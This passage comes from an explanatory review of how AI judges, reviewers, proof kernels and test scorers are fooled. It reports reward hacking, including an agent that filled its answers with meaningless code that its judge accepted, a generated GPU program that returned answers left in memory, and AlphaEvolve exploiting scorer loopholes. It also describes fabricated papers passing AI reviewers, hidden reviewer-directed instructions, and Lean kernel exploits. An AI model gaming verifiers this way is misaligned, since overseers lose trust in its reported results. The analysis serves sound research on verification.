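| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% medical, 75.8% science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% in both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the medical model's score from the panel, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. In science, the panel's score rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then stalled. With the strong judge, the reward and the panel's score stayed close together throughout.

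With larger generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. This agrees with the 2022 finding that larger generators do not exploit a proxy more than smaller ones do.

The two judges looked much more alike when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts. On a 100-point measure of agreement, the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while the strong one scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel's members. These small gaps on a fixed set of answers went with a very large difference in training.

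Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three groups. In 36% the answer met only part of an item, in 35% the judge gave credit for something the answer did not say, and in 29% the judge accepted a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong judge, in nearly the same proportions.

Even a perfect judge would not have fixed the rubrics. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it compared the answers without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, conciseness by 2.9 and overall quality by 1.0.

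The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. About 90% of their weight was for mentioning facts, adding disclaimers and formatting the answer well, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could be wrong. The trained model's answers became almost three times as long and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

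The 78.4% may overstate the damage. In the rubric-free comparison, the models were instructed to score conciseness and pay special attention to false claims, which put long answers at a disadvantage. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, overall quality fell by only 0.2 points. Each configuration was also trained only once. Still, the strong judge clearly helped by this measure too, cutting the fall in overall quality from 2.3 points with the weak judge to 1.0 in medicine, and from about 1.7 to 0.3 in science.

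Mahmoud and colleagues also found a low-effort way to tell when to stop training. They put the rubric in the prompt, let the model write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood came closest to the with-rubric level within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judge, the training reward gave no such signal. The method can work without a panel because the model has already learned something about what the rubric's words mean, and the judge's verdicts alone don't contain that information.

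### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

A generator can also get past a judge with text that is not an answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated smartphone in which AI agents carry out tasks with email, a calendar and other apps. A verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent replied to, and it uses a judge model for free text.

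In search tasks, the judge checks only the agent's final message to the user. During training, an agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code, full of nested "if" conditions. When a user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events, for example, the agent replied with a long piece of template code that contained no meaningful information, and the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues then added a second check, for style, that did not depend on the task. They report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

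A style check works here because the messages look nothing like normal ones. It would be much less effective against a fluent message that named the wrong contact.

Giving the judge a narrower job also helped a lot. Froger and colleagues tested their verifier on 450 hand-labelled agent runs. A judge model that received all the actions and criteria in one prompt accepted runs too readily, and only 53% of those it accepted were correct. When the same model judged only the free text and ordinary code checked the rest, 99% of the accepted runs were correct. Replacing that model with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 made the combined verifier slightly less accurate. However, the agents were simply attempting the benchmark, so the 99% figure does not show how reliable the verifier would be in training.

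### Freezing the judge, retraining it, or using one model for both jobs

A developer can keep the judge fixed, retrain it as the generator changes, or have one model do both jobs.

A frozen judge is simple, and its scores can be compared across stages of training. But the generator moves towards outputs that were not in the judge's own training data. A more capable generator can also be harder to check even if it wasn't trained against the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of a weaker generator's wrong outputs, but only 17% of a stronger one's.

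Retraining the judge on the generator's latest outputs deals with this directly. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts if developers split the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new proxy for each:

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The extra term, $\beta d \log k$, is the benefit of retraining. Taken literally, the formula also implies that ten rounds would make the peak quality ten times as high, but quality can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely. The formula assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ never change, although mistakes presumably become harder to spot as the generator improves. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

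Retraining also requires new labels from something more reliable than the judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short strings that fooled a judge and retrained it to reject them. During later training, the average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judge prevented a repeat of all eight earlier collapses. Another search still found new strings that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

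Using one model as both generator and judge is cheapest, and the judge improves along with the generator. But the model tends to miss the same kinds of errors it makes. A common version treats the model's most frequent answer to a question as the correct one. In one such run, the accuracy of the reward fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which every reward based only on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse on large training sets. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when researchers chose the problems carefully instead of at random.

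### Checking the verifier's criticisms

For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek retrained the verifier and used one model to both write and check proofs. The proofs are in ordinary mathematical language, so a proof assistant's kernel can't check them.

Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score. If the mathematicians' score was $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, its reward was

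$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right score can get the full reward even if it made up the problems it listed. So mathematicians also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used those grades to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the criticisms are real and justify the score. The verifier's reward became $R_{\text{score}}$ times the meta-verifier's grade, if the response followed the required format.

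The average grade for the verifier's criticisms then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, and its grades were also part of the training reward, so the rise is weak evidence that the criticisms really improved.

Next came the generator. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded honest self-assessment:

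$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is high when the generator's own score matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier gives its reasons a high score. A generator that writes a worthless proof gets 0 if it scores the proof as perfect, but it can get 0.24 if it correctly explains why the proof fails. It gets the full reward of 1 for a proof that both it and the verifier score as perfect, even if the proof is wrong and both missed the error.

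As the generator improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling too. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks.

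The final model wrote the proofs and checked them. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human scored 90. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

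If a verifier needs a meta-verifier, the meta-verifier may need a checker too. Shao and colleagues make the good point that each level has an easier job. Finding a flaw in a ten-page proof is hard, but it is easy to check a claim that the third line divides by zero. The chain of checkers can therefore end with people grading a modest number of criticisms.

This works for criticisms that the verifier invents, but not for flaws it misses, because then there is no criticism to check. To catch missed flaws, the method relies on repeating the analysis 64 times. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 4%. But if the model can't recognise that kind of flaw, all 64 will miss it, and the next verifier will learn from the automatic labels that such proofs are correct.

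Shared errors of this kind are probably common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and repeated analyses by one model are presumably even more alike. They also describe generators trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The generators' outputs also fooled the stronger "gold" judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. Adding another model to check the first may therefore not be enough, and people or an exact verifier must eventually check some of the accepted work.

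### Can model reviewers spot a fabricated paper?

Competition proofs are a favourable case because experts can grade them fairly quickly and mostly agree on the grades. Research papers take much longer to check, but models already review many of them. At ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, detection software flagged 21% of 75,800 reviews (about 16,000) as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), though such software makes mistakes. Some papers at another conference, ICML 2025, contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to review them favourably.

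*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether completely invented research could pass review by AI models. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers without running any experiments. Depending on the strategy, it exaggerated the gains, chose flattering comparisons, added impressive-looking statistics, polished the presentation or hid a gap in a proof. Three OpenAI models then reviewed the papers. To set a realistic standard for acceptance, the researchers had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 and compared the scores with the conference's decisions.

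The model reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82.0%. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it an accepting score. Asking them specifically to look for fabrication made little difference, and their accuracy at detecting it was barely better than chance.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that 82% is the share of papers AI reviewers accepted in the most successful set-up, and that no conference accepted these papers. The reviewing models are also old now. However, the test was easier for the reviewers because GPT-5 received no feedback from them. An author with access to a similar reviewer could generate many drafts and submit the one the reviewer scored highest, which is best-of-n against a learned verifier.

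A meta-verifier like DeepSeek's might help with the reviewers that raised serious concerns but still accepted the paper, because it checks whether a score follows from the written criticisms. It would not help when the reviewer missed the problems entirely.

Newer models are much better at noticing ordinary errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and flipped signs to misquoted sources and abstracts that contradicted the paper. These are some of the detection rates:

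| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical (several models with tools) | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 36.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | – |

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical themselves. It runs code to check numbers, checks equations with algebra software, and retrieves the papers that a manuscript cites. Retrieval mattered most in astrophysics, where Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors and no other system caught more than 27%. Two smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically on reviews found under 3% of the errors in both fields.

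For most systems, fewer than 10% of the issues raised on clean copies were false alarms, so the good reviewers were not just flagging everything. Their misses are harder to interpret because some of the planted errors were trivial, and a human referee might not have mentioned them.

The choice of model matters a lot, which may explain why other studies are more negative. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received. Giving the reviewers the figures raised their scores slightly and made them worse at finding errors.

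Finding a planted error is also easier than detecting fabrication, because a flipped sign contradicts something else in the paper, while an invented table of results can be consistent with the rest. More careful reading may not help much, because the evidence isn't in the manuscript. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit by Luo and colleagues (2026) that looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI-generated research, where half the cases had such flaws. Auditors who saw only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With records of how the AI system had done the work, they were right 81.5% of the time.

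## Can a formal proof checker accept a wrong result?

Lean's kernel applies fixed rules to every step of a proof, so it isn't affected by the polished writing that helped fabricated papers get past AI reviewers. Lean still accepted several false or misleading results in 2026. In some cases the formal statement differed from the claim it was supposed to express, and in others the kernel had a bug.

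### How Lean works

Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. A theorem in Lean has a name, a statement and a proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for programmers, starts with a tiny one:

`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by sorry`

The statement is the part between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Here the proof is `sorry`, because the author hasn't written it yet.

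Lean users rarely write out every logical step of a proof. They write short commands that run programs called *tactics*, which work out the steps. Lean assembles the results into a *proof term*, a complete and detailed version of the argument, and sends it to the kernel. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course, describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. Even if a tactic has bugs or the user is an AI system that guesses a lot, the kernel should reject a bad proof term.

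Most statements also need definitions, usually from a library. The main library, Mathlib, has about 2.5 million lines, and human experts check it carefully. A one-line statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the statement means.

Lean also lets authors invent notation and run their own programs while it processes a file, which is convenient for mathematicians but gives a dishonest author many ways to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit the system. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. This precaution is reasonable even without any intent to deceive, because training may have rewarded the model for anything that Lean accepted.

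In its November 2026 post, Xena recommends asking four questions about a Lean proof, especially an AI-generated one: Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a kernel bug?

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Xena gives a formal version that looks right at first:

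$$\forall\, a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}, \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

In Lean, $\mathbb{N}$ includes zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway because it is well-formed. But if the kernel works, nobody can prove it, so anyone who tried would eventually discover the mistake.

A Lean expert can spot this error in two lines of code. Other statements are much harder to check. Someone has formalised the statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a Google DeepMind collection of conjectures. The formal statement needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which doesn't yet have all the necessary definitions.

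Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups has the same problem. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The file with the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully, and thinks the proof by Axiom's system is by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

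This argument is good, though it sounds circular. If the definition of one sporadic group contained a typo and described some other group, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. Most random mistakes in a precise theorem probably make it false in a similar way.

A proof doesn't reveal mistakes in its statement that make the theorem easier to prove. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every finite group, the classification would be trivially true. The proof would also still be valid if the list had an extra entry that isn't a simple group.

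The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the real theorem is. Let $m$ be the chance that a statement is misformalised, $a$ the chance that the generator can prove it if it is, and $c$ the chance that the generator can prove it if it is correct. Once there is a proof, the chance that the statement is misformalised is

$$\frac{m\,a}{m\,a + (1-m)\,c}.$$

The calculation is the same as for the hacked share. With invented numbers, let $m$, the chance of misformalisation before a proof is found, be 10%. For a theorem that people have already proved, such as the classification, the chance $c$ of proving a correct formal statement might be 80%, and a random slip might leave a provable statement 5% of the time. A proof then reduces the chance of misformalisation from 10% to 0.7%. For a famous open problem, $c$ might be only 2%, and a proof increases the chance of misformalisation to 22%.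 If the generator also writes the formal statement, and has learned in training to write statements that it can prove, the chance $a$ that a misformalised statement is proved might be 80%. For the same open problem, a proof then raises the chance of misformalisation to 82%.

To test Lean, Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading statement. It was supposed to express Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In effect, Karazoupis replaced the condition that the two primes add up to the even number with the condition that their sum minus the even number is zero. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so $6 - 20$ is $0$, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards.

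All six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran correctly accepted the proof, because it does prove that statement. But of the 999,998 targets he checked with ordinary integers, only 6 is the sum of 3 and 3. A reader could easily miss this, because the proof uses standard arithmetic, the standard definition of a prime and no extra axioms. Trying the statement on a single number such as 20 reveals the problem.

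Even when the formal statement is correct, a checked proof of it doesn't show that the written paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that the Lean version does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is faithful, the theorem is still true. But the written argument may contain errors that Lean didn't check, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it or reuse one of its steps.

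Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no algorithm can solve. So no program can faithfully translate every possible text. This has little bearing on whether a mathematician can compare one short theorem with its formal version, which people do routinely.

### Does the code compile, and does it prove the theorem as stated?

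Small proof projects are simple to compile, but large ones can need a computer that few referees have. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, he downloaded 13 million lines of code and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. It compiled after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

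Code that compiles today may also fail under a later release of Lean. *The Footprint Moved*, from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, describes a check of 26 Lean files behind the site's claims. Two no longer compiled under the latest release, although nobody had changed them. The repairs did not change the theorems, but a claim that code compiles should include the version of Lean.

A file can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. It may rely on an earlier result whose proof is `sorry`, or on an axiom that the author added. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and for ordinary mathematics the list should contain only three standard ones. An unfinished proof shows up as an extra axiom.

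*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why this list matters. While using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review tool, the company's researchers found a function whose compiled code gave a different answer from its definition in Lean's logic. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor displayed the blue check marks that normally mean a proof is complete. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof relied on an extra axiom that lets Lean accept the results of compiled code. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen it. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

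An author can also change the notation so that a theorem looks familiar but means something else. Rute (2025) discussed this trick and a case in which a DeepSeek model got Lean to accept proofs it should have rejected. He proposed an official tool that would recheck exported proofs in a trusted kernel and track their axioms. Lean's developers have since built one, called Comparator.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

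A kernel bug can be much more serious than a misleading statement, because it may let someone prove a contradiction. In Lean's logic, as in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could use the same bug to "prove" both a conjecture and its negation.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

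The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of complicated data-type definition. (Leonardo de Moura created Lean and co-founded the Lean FRO, which develops it.) On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long Collatz proof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

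Some people suggested restricting the advanced programming features that Kumar's proof used, since an ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the bug. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker could get around such restrictions by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject a bad definition however it arrives.

Lean had already released a fix on 22 July for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in more direct ways. The bug was therefore much less serious than the Collatz one.

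After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to find several more bugs in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists the fixes, and one of the bugs could have led Comparator users who relied only on the official kernel to accept a false proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a contradiction, all reported by Selsam using OpenAI's internal models. Two relied on bugs in the kernel, and the third on a bug in the memory management of the software the kernel runs on.

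Lean is not the only proof assistant with this problem. People using Claude found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, an older system.

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that kernels like Lean's do too much. Systems such as HOL Light start from a few simple principles and construct everything else from them, including complicated data types. Because this construction happens outside the kernel, a mistake in it can't cause a contradiction. Lean builds these data types into the kernel, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel. Paulson admits that constructing them is tedious and that Isabelle, the system he works on, has had bugs too. Lean's developers seem to accept part of his criticism, since they are working on simpler kernels.

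The people who exposed these bugs were all looking for them or wanted to demonstrate them. Kumar used the Collatz proof in launching a company whose product relies on a different, formally verified checker. Selsam's reports came from deliberate adversarial testing. Nobody appears to have documented the very different case of a model discovering a kernel bug during training because invalid proofs earn it a reward.

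The absence of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because companies publish little about what happens in their training runs and models have learned to exploit many weaker verifiers. The DeepSeek case shows that a model can get bad proofs past Lean without a kernel bug. If a model can find a kernel bug when asked to, a model of similar ability might find one when a reward depends on it.

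### Comparator and second kernels

Lean's *Comparator* is a tool for checking a proof from someone you don't trust. You write a *challenge* file that contains the theorem's statement but no proof. The other party submits a *solution* file with the same statement and a proof.

Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. It exports the proof as plain data, which can't run programs. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the statement and every definition it uses match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. This defeats notation tricks, hidden axioms and programs that tamper with the kernel.

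The guarantee holds only if the challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy and you have not compiled the solution beforehand, since that could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must also work, and the kernel must be correct. If you add nanoda, a separate Lean kernel written in Rust, only one of the two kernels has to be correct.

Kumar's false proof violated the assumption about the kernel. It contained no hidden axiom or altered statement, so Comparator's other checks could not detect it. The bad definition was still present after the export, and the official kernel accepted it there too. In July, Comparator's example configuration had nanoda switched off.

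Turning it on would not necessarily have helped, because the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version made the check missing from the official kernel but had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report to Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) therefore advises anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

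An up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. The checker lean4lean would not have, because its code for handling these data types was ported from the official kernel and contained the same bug. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some bugs with the official kernel, although the manual describes it as independently developed.

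Paulson wrote two days after the fix that he didn't know of any case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared independent checking to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken as well. But nanoda rejected all the false proofs from Selsam's first search and two exploits that an OpenAI agent built from one of the September bugs. These were tests, and nobody was relying on the proofs, but they show that a second kernel can catch errors the first one misses.

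Nanoda accepted the false proof from another September bug. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have that bug, so it would probably have rejected the proof, even though it is less independent than Nanoda.

Two kernels protect less against an adversary than their separate error rates suggest. Suppose each has a bug that affects one in a million ordinary proofs. If the bugs are unrelated, both kernels would wrongly accept about one in a trillion ordinary proofs. But somebody who knows both bugs can write a proof that triggers both, as Kumar's did, and that proof is almost certain to pass. An extra kernel helps mainly by forcing the attacker to find another bug.

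The Lean Kernel Arena helps developers find bugs first by testing kernels against a shared collection of proofs. In November 2026 it had 97 invalid proofs that a kernel should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. These are the results for the kernels that come with Lean:

| Kernel | Language | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
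| Official | C++ | 97 | 150 | 34 minutes |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 | 16 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 | 144 | 17 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 | 144 | 10 minutes |

None of these five accepted an invalid proof. Con-leche and con-ron declined to process the cases missing from their rows, which is safe but sometimes inconvenient. Nine of the 36 checkers in the Arena accepted at least one invalid proof. The good results for the main kernels show that their developers have fixed the bugs in the collection, but those 97 proofs may not expose a new bug.

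Lean's developers have also tried to rule out whole classes of bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under close human supervision, wrote the proof checker con-leche and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking algorithm can't accept a contradiction.

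The official kernel checked that proof, but this circularity is a small problem in practice. It would make con-leche unsafe only if the consistency proof exploited a bug in the official kernel and no reviewer noticed. Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche's code into a running program, could also have a bug. Con-ron addresses that risk by translating con-leche into Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to appear in Rust's compiler as well.

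Since October, users have been able to run one command to check a project with all four additional kernels and with a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory becomes corrupted. But the additional kernels can't yet handle the largest developments. One repository already has more than 50 million lines of code, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current method does not scale to that size.

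None of this helps if the challenge is wrong. Comparator's documentation gives an example of a challenge that asks the solver to fill in a definition. Suppose you want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, so you ask for a proposition equivalent to it, expecting "true" or "false". The solver can answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove in one line that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, and so would additional kernels. The documentation says that someone or something else must always check such answers.

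Comparator also assumes that you wrote or checked the challenge yourself. OpenAI's challenge file for its paper on Lech's conjecture contained only the corollary, so Comparator could confirm only the corollary.

### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, two people who work in formal verification bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts for at least 48 hours. The proof can either exploit a bug or have a subtly wrong statement. To count, it must be published within a year and pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it and discuss it on Lean's public chat forum.

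The man betting that this will happen has a background in security and formal methods. He argues that companies have a strong financial motive to train models on Lean proofs, because Lean gives a clear reward, and that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. The part he finds uncertain is whether the cheating will get past expert readers, but he thinks it will, because models are improving quickly and people often misread code. He adds that attackers have exploited the physics of memory chips to change data that software was supposed to protect, so no one can be sure of having considered every possible attack.

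His opponent, who writes programs that extend Lean, also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that experts will catch a false proof in time. An exploit has to use unusual features, which programmers can often find with a simple text search. They can also check a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel tends to fail another check. For example, the faulty definition in the Collatz proof produces an error if you write it out as ordinary Lean code. The exported proof is plain data, so experts can examine it safely for as long as they like.

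The Collatz case supports him to some extent. Three days passed between Kumar's announcement and Gopinathan's report of the exact bug, but people who reviewed the proof could already tell that it was a cheat. Any expert would also have been suspicious of it. A false proof of a less famous and more plausible result would get less scrutiny, although the bet requires at least two experts to look at it.

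His argument is much weaker for very large proofs and for wrong statements. He himself worries about a small exploit hidden in 100 million lines of code, and he admits that he has said little about misformalisation on the trusted side. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture has no suspicious features for a text search to find, though it is short enough for an expert to read in minutes. But if a new proof depended on 10,000 lines of definitions, as a proof of the Hodge conjecture would, two experts could easily spend more than 48 hours on them without finding a subtle mistake. If he loses, the cause will probably be a wrong statement rather than a kernel bug.

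### Which failure is likeliest, and which would be worst?

Misformalisation is much more likely than a kernel failure. When Artificial Wasteland checked its own 26 files, all six kernel checks accepted every file after the two repairs. But thirteen statements on the website were stronger than what the files proved, and the reviewers listed another twenty possible problems. This is rough evidence, because it comes from one unusual website and AI agents did the reading. Still, the pattern is what you would expect, since kernel exploits have so far required a deliberate search, while anyone can write a wrong statement by accident.

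If a statement is short and uses Mathlib's definitions, a reader can greatly reduce this risk with little effort by reading it carefully and trying a few examples. This would have exposed both the error involving zero in Fermat's Last Theorem and the one involving subtraction in Goldbach's conjecture. For statements that rely on thousands of lines of new definitions, people can prove basic facts about each definition, such as that a supposed sporadic group has the right number of elements. These proofs would catch definitions that are too broad, which a proof of the main theorem does not.

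The worst failure would be a model discovering, during training, a bug that affected every kernel in use. A wrong definition spoils only the results that depend on it, but a bug that let the model prove a contradiction would let it "prove" any statement. The model could then earn the full reward on every problem without solving any of them. Egashira and colleagues found that a model ignored an exploit that worked only half the time, but this one would always work. If the false proofs entered a shared library, other people's theorems would depend on them.

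If a model learned to exploit the kernel that supplied its reward, the training record alone might not reveal the failure. This is a good reason to use different kernels for the final check, since the model's proofs would then have to pass kernels it had not learned to exploit.

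## How often do AI agents pass tests without doing the task?

Few programs come with a formal proof, so developers mostly check code by running it with a verifier, such as a test suite, a timer or a script that computes a score. These verifiers are easier to fool than a proof kernel, partly because an AI agent can run commands and edit files, often on the same computer as the verifier.

### Two cases from 2025

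In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced large speed-ups from its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites programs for graphics chips to make them faster. The verifier ran the original program, then the new one, and checked that their outputs matched. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes one new program that passed without doing any calculation. The original program had left its answer in memory, and the new one returned whatever was already there, so it produced the correct output in almost no time.

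Outside researchers found this exploit and a few others, which Sakana had not noticed before releasing the system and its programs. Running the new program first would have exposed this exploit, because the memory would not yet have contained the answer.

AlphaEvolve's loopholes, which Georgiev and colleagues described that November, were in numerical scorers. One came from checking only at sample points that a function never goes below zero. If the points are $0, 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$, the function

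$$f(x) = -\sin^2(\pi N x)$$

is zero at every one of those points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. A scorer can close this loophole if it knows how steep the function can get. If the slope never exceeds $L$, a function that is at least $L/2N$ at every sample can't fall below zero in between.

Some of the other loopholes AlphaEvolve found came from unreliable answers by cheap language models. The search also sometimes tended toward trivial solutions, and Georgiev and colleagues had to design the scorer to avoid them. As an extra check on one family of constructions, they compared the actual sizes for several prime numbers with a formula derived by another AI system.

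### Four ways to pass

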